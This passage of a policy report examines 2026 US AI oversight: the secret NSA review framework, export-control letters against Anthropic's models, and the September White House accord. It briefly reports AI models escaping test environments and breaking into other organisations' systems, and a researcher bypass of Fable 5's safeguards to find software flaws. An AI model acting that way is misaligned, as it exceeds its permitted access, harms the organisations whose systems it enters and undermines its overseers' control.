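Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official told reporters that it had been finished on time, but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials met companies to go through the framework. Forlini's sources said the attendees included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. But *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) found that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions. The government has not published a list of developers that have agreed to take part.

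One publicly known limit of the programme is that it will not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. The White House told major developers this on the day of the meeting, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said the same day that he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice, which may explain the exemption. But the exemption removes review where mistakes are hardest to correct, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

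Later in August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". He did not name the companies involved or say whether any had shown the agency an unreleased model. Defense One notes that "access" might mean using a company's ordinary service, running a copy inside a government network or getting a model to test the security of classified networks. His remark is good evidence of what the NSA wants, but it does not establish that reviews had begun.

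The court papers give better evidence of activity. Bot Mutiny's account lists 28 records, nearly all emails, notifying AI labs which trusted partners the government had cleared for pre-release access to a covered model. The records date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners about five weeks before they finished the framework, and they continued afterwards.

Members of Congress from both parties asked for more information. In June, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote a letter about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). On 3 August, five Democratic senators sent the administration nine questions (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked what standards make a model too risky, which legal powers the government would use to restrict one, whether independent experts could join the benchmarking, and how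 a company could submit technical evidence or appeal. The senators wanted Congress to set the rules by statute, and warned that customers might switch to Chinese models if they could not predict whether an American one would stay available.

Twenty-eight organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump in September to publish the framework. In their letter, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, they accepted that some parts might need to stay secret but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. They argued that sharing these only with the largest companies would put smaller labs at a disadvantage.

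According to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It also asked who was taking part in the programme and what its legal basis was. By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The two sides also reached an agreement that month. But the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

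The government refused on 30 October. It listed 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. One is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The only record it listed on the programme's legal authority is a draft of the executive order, dated 24 May. The framework was still secret in early November 2026, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government may withhold it.

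The government's reasons are hard to reconcile with what it said in August. It now relies partly on an exemption for national security, which covers only properly classified information. In August, the White House official defended the secrecy by telling Axios that the administration need not "broadcast" material just because it was unclassified. It may be that only some passages are classified, but the government would then normally have to release the rest, and it maintains that it cannot reasonably separate out any part.

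Because the text is secret, even basic questions about its scope are open. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, some of which have their own testing institutes.

### Arguments over the design

The NSA both sets the threshold and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the process can catch the agency's errors. If the benchmark contains a badly chosen task, or the cut-off is too high, a dangerous model could pass unnoticed.

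There is still a good case for giving the NSA the job. Few civilian agencies can match its experience in both breaking into networks and defending them. Publishing the test tasks could help attackers and would let developers train their models to do well or badly on them. A single decision-maker is also faster than a committee, which matters when companies release new models every few weeks.

But the NSA also wants to use these models. Defense One cites *New York Times* reporting that the agency has been testing Mythos on American military networks and assessing how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 calls for national security staff to get the most advanced models without delay. An agency that gains early access whenever it designates a model has a reason to set the threshold low. It may also prefer to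 keep quiet about a flaw it could exploit abroad.

The Federation proposes putting an assessor between the developers and the agencies. The Defense Department would choose the assessor from its federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already do cybersecurity work for the government and have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation concedes that using an assessor would add time and cost, though existing contracts would limit both. The assessor would probably catch technical mistakes, but it would do less to counter the NSA's own interests, because the centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

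**The criteria for trusted partners are unpublished.** Early access to a strong hacking model is valuable because a partner can fix its systems before its competitors know what is wrong with theirs. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns of favouritism and gives the hypothetical example of the administration secretly approving the Republican National Committee as a partner before an election while refusing the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence of such favouritism, but outsiders could not easily detect it.

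The government says it withholds the names because they come from confidential customer lists. Foreign spies could also use a public list to find places to steal a model. Both are fair reasons to withhold names, but neither explains why the criteria are secret. The Federation proposes that NIST publish the criteria, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, and base them on the function an organisation performs. A water utility could then see whether it qualified without learning who else had. This is the easiest of the proposals to adopt, because it requires no new law and reveals neither the benchmark nor the partners.

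**The benchmark tests only cyber capability.** The order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. Biden's reporting rules had covered biological weapons and models' ability to copy themselves, as well as cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service sees the new order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to security against threats like hacking.

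Supporters of the narrow scope can answer that hacking was the danger that had already appeared and is easier to measure than most. A test can show whether a model broke into a computer, but nobody can safely check whether its advice would produce a working weapon. CAISI can also test models for other dangers under separate voluntary agreements. A broader benchmark would probably have taken longer than the 60 days the order allowed.

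Even for hacking, a score for one model can mislead. Before the order, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) recommended choosing developers for review instead of individual models, reasoning that a system's abilities depend on its model, computing power and scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. A model that falls just short of the threshold in June might exceed it in September with better scaffolding and no new training. Reviewing developers would catch more of these changes but would also cover many harmless products.

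A review tied to release may also start too late. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. A review before release would not necessarily have begun by then. The order lets developers approach the government about unfinished models but does not require them to.

**The order provides no money.** The clearinghouse is unfunded, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it is unclear what resources the benchmark will need and which organisations should do the technical work. A benchmark loses its value once most new models pass it, so agencies must keep paying for harder tasks. The agencies could, however, start without waiting for Congress, and the NSA already had specialists and computers. Those existing resources may be enough to review a handful of models a year, but they are less help to CISA, which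 must also protect civilian government networks and extend services to state and local authorities.

**A developer may decline the review.** The Congressional Research Service warns that coverage will have gaps if major developers do not take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Companies have reason to hesitate because officials may ask probing questions about a model's design and training data, and spies could target the government systems that hold the answers.

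The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) presents the bargain as an "early look" at powerful models without a licensing system. Cairncross argued more broadly that regulation would strangle the industry and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was finished. He wants a flexible structure in which companies and the government exchange information quickly. A voluntary scheme can start sooner than a statutory one, and companies may speak more freely to officials who cannot punish them. But speed does not justify letting developers opt out, because Congress could require them to submit models for testing and still let an agency update the tests as often as it liked.

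So far the larger companies have mostly cooperated. Forlini reports that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release in July, and OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. Both companies acted after the Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic, so it is hard to tell how voluntary their cooperation was.

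## Export-control orders against released models

The Commerce Department's 12 June 2026 directive to Anthropic relied on export law, which exists to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign rivals. It doesn't give officials the power to approve products for sale to Americans. But Commerce treated any foreigner's use of two Anthropic models as an export, which led Anthropic to withdraw them from customers everywhere, including Americans.

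### How export law reaches software and know-how

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce require a licence before certain civilian products leave the country. BIS applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover physical goods, software and "technology". Technology means information needed to develop, produce or use another item, such as the design of a machine tool. The regulations generally don't cover services, although separate rules restrict helping with missiles or with chemical and biological weapons.

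A company can export technology or source code without sending it abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing either one in the United States to someone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident is a "deemed export", which the regulations treat as an export to that person's home country. An engineering firm in Ohio may therefore need the same licence to show a controlled design to a Chinese employee in its office as to email it to Shanghai.

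Most licence requirements come from a public control list, which classifies items by their technical features, or from rules about particular uses and users. Commerce can also send a confidential "is-informed" letter, which requires one company to seek a licence for the transactions it specifies. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing a broader rule.

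Commerce had tried once before to control frontier models, through the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule capped chip exports to many countries and put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said had stifled innovation, and did not enforce it. Commerce therefore had no working entry for frontier models on the control list in June 2026 and had to find another basis for controlling them.

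### The letters of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. It had also approved the release, according to an unnamed person close to the company cited in teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

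The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company needed a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's copy of the letter. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, but kept its older models available.

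Lutnick's order did not forbid Anthropic to serve American citizens, but it affected them in practice because the company could not tell which of its users were citizens. Business customers had a similar problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warned them to trace every internal tool, automated agent and sales platform that might pass a foreign colleague's request to one of the models.

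On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter removing the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list included major American companies and government agencies, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Fable 5 remained under export control. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

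Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which additional American and foreign partners could use it.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported bypass in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. For future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic promised to give officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with staff to help them test. It also promised to report serious bypasses quickly and set aside computing power for government research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's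 Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic described its promises as partly existing practice and partly its own proposals, so it is hard to tell which of them were conditions for lifting the requirement.

### Two accounts of the bypass

Officials acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify software flaws. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much that mattered.

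*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's side as given by David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when the company refused. He compared what the bypass made possible to a working cyber weapon and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product before safety.

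Anthropic described the weakness as narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the shutdown, it said the bypass had turned up a few minor, already known flaws and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and competitors' models.

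The comparison comes from the company with the most to gain from it, but outsiders who had the report could repeat the comparison on models already on sale. If the comparison is right, the order did little to keep this ability from a foreign army. Sacks's other charge is harder to assess because Anthropic did not say in either statement whether officials had first asked it to fix or withdraw the model.

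The dispute was partly about how severe a bypass must be before the government should act, because there was no agreed standard. Anthropic thinks that no developer can yet make a model immune to bypasses, and that a general rule of recalling models over narrow ones would halt almost every frontier release. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a scale that scores a bypass on four criteria: how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could find it.

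### The two provisions that Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which covers emerging technologies essential to national security, and section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which covers foreign military intelligence. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the emerging-technology power.

Section 4817(b)(1), as reproduced in govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, expressly allows the Secretary to impose interim controls by "informing a person that a license is required". An is-informed letter fits those words well. But the Secretary may control only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and that subsection describes a process that the president leads with the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. Officials must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how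 controls would affect its development in the United States and whether controls would work. The process must also include a period for public comment.

No such review preceded the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). In his defence, interim controls are meant to let the government act before a slow process ends, and there may not be months for public comment when a model can break into computers. The wording still favours his critics, because "interim" describes only the control, and the identification comes before it. The government would have a stronger argument if it said that an earlier interagency process had already identified advanced AI, so new models needed no fresh review, but it would then have to point to that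 decision.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had asked Lutnick that question in a letter on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other models on sale had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard, and what it would take to restore access.

BIS can use the section on military intelligence without a process of identification. It may tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" of any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk of the item reaching certain countries' military-intelligence services or supporting their work. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, along with embargoed countries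 such as Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews licence applications under this section with a presumption of denial.

Lutnick had a plausible factual basis for naming this risk. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that publicly reported facts about the models' hacking abilities support a concern about foreign military intelligence, but it finds no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person in every country. The government could answer that a rule limited to listed countries would be easy to evade, because a Russian officer can open an account while pretending to be in Portugal. That argument might justify strict identity checks abroad, but it is a much weaker reason to bar a Canadian engineer whom Anthropic already employs and can identify.

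The two provisions partly make up for each other's weaknesses. The emerging-technology power isn't tied to particular countries but requires the technology to be identified first, while the military-intelligence section has no such requirement but covers only a short list of countries. Neither provision turns something into an export if it isn't one already.

### Weights, answers and remote use

A model's weights fit the regulations best. Rozenshtein calls them the actual technology item, and if they were controlled, a company would probably need a licence to send them abroad or give them to a foreign engineer in California. But the weights stay on the company's servers when customers use a model over the internet, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein points out that these staff might include some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards,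 and that over time such a control would make it harder for American developers to hire abroad.

A model's answers are a second candidate, because they do reach the user. Technology includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so if Fable 5 explained to a foreigner how to build a controlled hacking tool, that explanation might be technology. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick named the two models rather than any kind of answer, and that he did not specify which controlled items the answers would help someone make. A company also cannot export an answer that its model has not yet given. This theory would suit a narrower order requiring Anthropic to block specified kinds of output. It would justify a total ban only if the filters failed so often that Anthropic could not safely serve any foreign user, and whether they did was in dispute.

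Commerce's order depended on the hardest case to defend, which is that letting a foreigner use the model is itself an export. BIS had advised companies otherwise three times:

- In January 2009, BIS (2009) concluded that renting out computing power is a service outside the regulations, because the provider ships no software or technology to the customer. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about the customer's nationality.
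- In January 2011 it advised that a cloud provider does not make a deemed export merely because its foreign administrators may see customers' controlled data. DeButts (2014) treats this opinion and the other two as a series that lets providers serve foreign customers without export authorisation.
- In November 2014 it applied the same reasoning to people who use a finished program on someone else's server, in BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). They send in data and get results back, so there is no export of software.

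The last of these is the closest to a chatbot, and it also gives the government its best argument, because BIS added that there "may be export of technology in this context". Commerce could argue that an ordinary cloud program returns the customer's own data in a new form, while a frontier model returns expert knowledge that the customer did not have. The opinions are also letters about particular facts, not regulations. But the distinction again concerns the models' answers, while the order was about access to the models.

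Commerce could also point to distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to a very large number of questions to train a rival. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers amount to a copy of the model, selling answers starts to resemble selling the model. Harvard Law Review disagrees, comparing model access to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers read and write, but not object code, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct much of the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a deemed export. BIS has also said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. The comparison is persuasive when applied to foreigners inside the United States, though it would be weaker if distillation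 became cheap and routine.

Congress has given another reason to doubt the government's reading. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would extend export controls to remote access where using an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Congress would have little reason to grant that power if Commerce already had it. But Congress sometimes legislates to remove a doubt, and a court would find one chamber's vote weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant in 2018. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in August.

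BIS has since addressed a related matter by public rule. Its interim final rule of 16 November covers advanced chips and certain foreign data-centre activities that involve remote access to computing power, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) describes the rule's target as China's remote use of advanced computing. The rule does not settle whether asking an American model a question is an export, because that is a different act from renting a foreign data centre to train a model.

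A less-noticed limit comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which bars the president from using its powers to control "informational materials" such as books and films. Section 4817(b)(4) forbids the Secretary to use the emerging-technology power over anything the Act protects in this way, though Harvard Law Review treats the the restriction as one that the export regulations lack. No court has decided whether a model's answers are informational materials, but if one found that they were, one of Lutnick's two grounds could fail for that reason alone.

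### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

A judge nearly considered these questions. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in the federal court in Washington. It asked the court to cancel the directive and stop the government from enforcing it. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the directive went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that it had a contractual right to use the model. It also invoked the protection for informational materials.

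Legion had difficulty challenging the letter in court because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act. A challenger therefore has to show that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, and it is not enough to argue that Commerce gave poor reasons or relied on weak evidence. The strongest arguments against the letter, about identification and remote use, are of the kind that the Act still allows.

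Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, and the court never ruled on the merits. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Another challenge could easily end without a ruling too, since these controls lasted eighteen days and few lawsuits finish in that time. A developer that depends on the government's goodwill also has a strong reason to negotiate, as Anthropic did, instead of suing.

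### Whether voluntary review has become licensing

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models. It had planned to open them to everyone but, at the government's request, began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" for users. The company described the limit as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the models broadly.

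The Center for American Progress argues that these events, together with the secret framework under Executive Order 14409, amount to a licensing system. It concedes that no single step creates one, but says that officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and that a developer that resists knows what happened to Anthropic. Despite section 3(c) of the order, Commerce had come close to mandatory licensing through another law. The Center is a critic of the administration, and part of its case is about Trump's character and treatment of opponents, but it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

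Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that, because testing is voluntary, a company can apparently still release a model over the government's objections, but would risk a legal and financial backlash. After 12 June that risk was concrete, because Commerce could impose a licence requirement overnight, backed by criminal penalties and with little chance of a quick court ruling.

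The other reply is that the powers are old. Is-informed letters are an established tool, and Mayer Brown describes Commerce as using the tools it had against what it saw as a serious threat. The administration therefore didn't invent a power, but Commerce may still have stretched one. Just Security also describes the letters as established, but calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. *Legion* left open whether Commerce may stretch the power that far.

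Export control also does not fully substitute for requiring a licence to release a model, because it applies only to foreigners. A developer that could reliably check nationality could keep serving Americans while it argued with Commerce, so it would have far less to fear from a letter like Lutnick's. Building such checks for hundreds of millions of users would be expensive and unpopular, however, and the order would still apply to the developer's foreign staff.

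Developers have less assurance than they would under a licensing law, because an agency normally needs a reason and a procedure to withdraw a licence. If the anonymous account is right, Anthropic had the government's approval for Fable 5 and lost the use of the model three days after launch. The go-ahead OpenAI received appears to offer no more protection. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent process and technical standards.

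It is less clear how far the practice has continued. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 was generally available from its release on 1 September. Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, but Anthropic had chosen to restrict its Mythos models in April, before any government order, so the restriction is weak evidence of official control. The withheld records show that officials were still clearing early users of covered models on 17 September. The evidence since July fits a system in which the government sees some models early and has a say over their first users, but it does not establish that every frontier release needs permission. Because is-informed letters are confidential, another one might become public only if it forced a company to switch something off.

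Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could reduce that uncertainty without a new statute. Once officials know which technical features of a model worry them, BIS could publish a control in its temporary category for items not yet on the main list. Every developer could then check its model against the same threshold before launch. But the government would have to reveal more about that threshold than it has so far been willing to, and a court could still find that using a model over the internet is not an export.

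## Voluntary commitments and the September 2026 agreement with AI companies

In June 2026, Anthropic promised the government more access to its models while export controls were keeping two of them off the market. The White House has also obtained promises from companies that were under no order. On 29 September 2026, leaders of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump and promised to have their safety controls audited. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

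A president can get a promise like this when companies would rather make it than be seen refusing. By late September, AI companies had good reason to offer something. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. Calls for tighter rules were growing, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), and Trump was offering a gentler alternative. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Signing placed little burden on a company, while refusing would have made it noticeably absent from the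 White House when its competitors were there.

### What the six companies signed

Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump signed too. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which carries most of the text, gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", though most outlets call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It begins from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Companies that train and deploy frontier models then promise four layers of control:

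1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (how far they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The monitoring covers areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls are working and that someone fixes any problems.
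3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve.

The accord sets no deadline for any of this, so a company that had not hired an auditor by December could say it was still looking for one. No agency monitors compliance, and there is no penalty for breach. The signers say the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but they do not promise to publish the auditors' findings or send them to the government. The accord gives no role to CAISI, although it already tests models under separate agreements, including those with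 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that Digital Policy Alert (2026) dates to May.

The four layers resemble the way large companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and a committee of independent directors. For companies listed on American stock exchanges, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave that arrangement legal force after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The directors' committee must hire and oversee the outside auditor, a federally supervised board inspects the audit firms, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. AI evaluators have no settled auditing standard to apply, and under the accord a company can choose its own evaluator and decide how much to show it. The accord also doesn't define an independent director. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so he could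 replace a committee that displeased him.

According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety concerns some months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. If that is right, OpenAI's staff had seen the danger, and better monitoring would not have helped unless someone above the executives had acted on it. This suggests that the board might be the most important layer of oversight, and a committee that hears directly from the safety staff is a sensible answer. But the accord does not say that the committee can stop a training run or a release, and without that power, directors might do no more than learn of the warnings sooner.

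The signers disagreed about what should come next. The text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks treated it as a finished achievement and said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump compared it to a constitution and said AI companies should police themselves. Unlike a constitution, the accord is not enforceable in court. However, the FTC could bring a deception case against a company that publicly claimed to have the four layers when it did not.

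The reference to codification may be the accord's most useful sentence. The companies wrote that the controls are "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone" whether or not the law requires them. If Congress proposed to require the same four layers, a signer would find it awkward to argue that they were unnecessary or impossible. The signer could still object to the penalties or the choice of regulator.

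### The executive order of the same day

A few hours after unveiling a government website, America.gov, Trump signed the order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order and the accord with AI companies are separate documents, as Compton (2026) correctly reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, although Stanciuc presents the page with the executives' signatures as part of the order. The order binds federal agencies, within the limits of the law, and contains no requests or requirements for developers. The accord is addressed to developers but is not binding.

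The change of vocabulary applies to agencies' letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, while existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old term. "Super Intelligence", or "SI", has the same meaning that federal law already gives to artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, but in federal documents the term can now refer to something as simple as a spam filter. An agency's new "SI policy" therefore may not concern frontier models.

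Stanciuc reports only one individual task. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had to draft the legal definition by 28 November and advise on whether it should replace the one in the statute. The new definition could matter more than the change of name, though Congress would have to enact it first. Other federal laws borrow the existing definition, so a narrower or wider one could change which systems those laws cover.

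Neither document gives the NSA or CAISI new tasks or changes the voluntary review framework of June 2026. The accord's outside auditor examines whether a company's controls work, while the NSA's benchmark measures what a model can do, so the audit does not replace that review.

### The commitments of July 2023

President Biden had used the same method three years earlier. In May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris called the heads of four AI companies to the White House and told them they had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" to make their products safe. On 21 July Biden announced eight commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability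 AI. Apple became the sixteenth company to join in July 2024.

| Subject | Commitments of July 2023 | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Inside and outside experts try to draw harmful behaviour from a model before release | Monitoring during training and deployment, with an outside auditor checking the controls |
| Model weights | Invest in protection against hackers and insiders | Not mentioned |
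| Sharing information | Share safety information with governments and other companies | Regular meetings on standards and best practices |
| Flaws found by outsiders | Encourage outsiders to find and report them | Not mentioned |
| Public reports | Publish each model's capabilities, limits and suitable uses | Not mentioned |
| AI-made sound and images | Develop watermarks or other ways to identify them | Not mentioned |
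| Research | Give priority to risks such as bias and loss of privacy | Not mentioned |
| Social benefit | Build AI to help with problems such as disease and climate change | Not mentioned |
| Board oversight | Not mentioned | An independent committee of directors |
| Duration | Until regulation covers substantially the same issues | No end date |

The 2023 list is longer than the accord, but several of its promises were easy to keep. For example, almost any AI company can say that it is working on a problem such as disease. The 2023 testing promise ended at release, whereas the accord covers models in use, which suits systems that act on their own for hours. The main thing missing from the accord is public reporting. Outsiders could check whether a company had published an account of its model's limits, as promised in 2023, but they cannot see whether an internal audit team has done its job.

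The signers also changed. Of the six companies in the accord, only xAI had not made the earlier commitments. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but not the 2026 accord, although both develop their own models. Nvidia signed the accord, but it is mainly a chipmaker, and the four layers apply only to companies that train and deploy frontier models.

Three months after the Biden administration announced the first voluntary commitments, Executive Order 14110 turned parts of two of them, on testing and on model weights, into mandatory disclosure requirements.

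No one formally cancelled the 2023 commitments when Biden left office. But in March 2025 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had removed them from its website. The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' promises, had noticed the change first. Anthropic said it still stood by the commitments. The episode shows that it is hard to tell whether an old promise is still in force when no agency is responsible for it.

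### Did companies keep the 2023 promises?

Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and looked for public evidence that each of the sixteen companies had met the criteria, so a company's score measures its publicly visible actions.

The sixteen companies scored just over 50 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

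These scores do not show that eleven companies left their weights unprotected, because a developer that had excellent security but published nothing about it would get no credit. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail, since the description would also help a thief. Some of the companies in the second group were also less involved with frontier models, so commitments written for the largest developers fitted them poorly.

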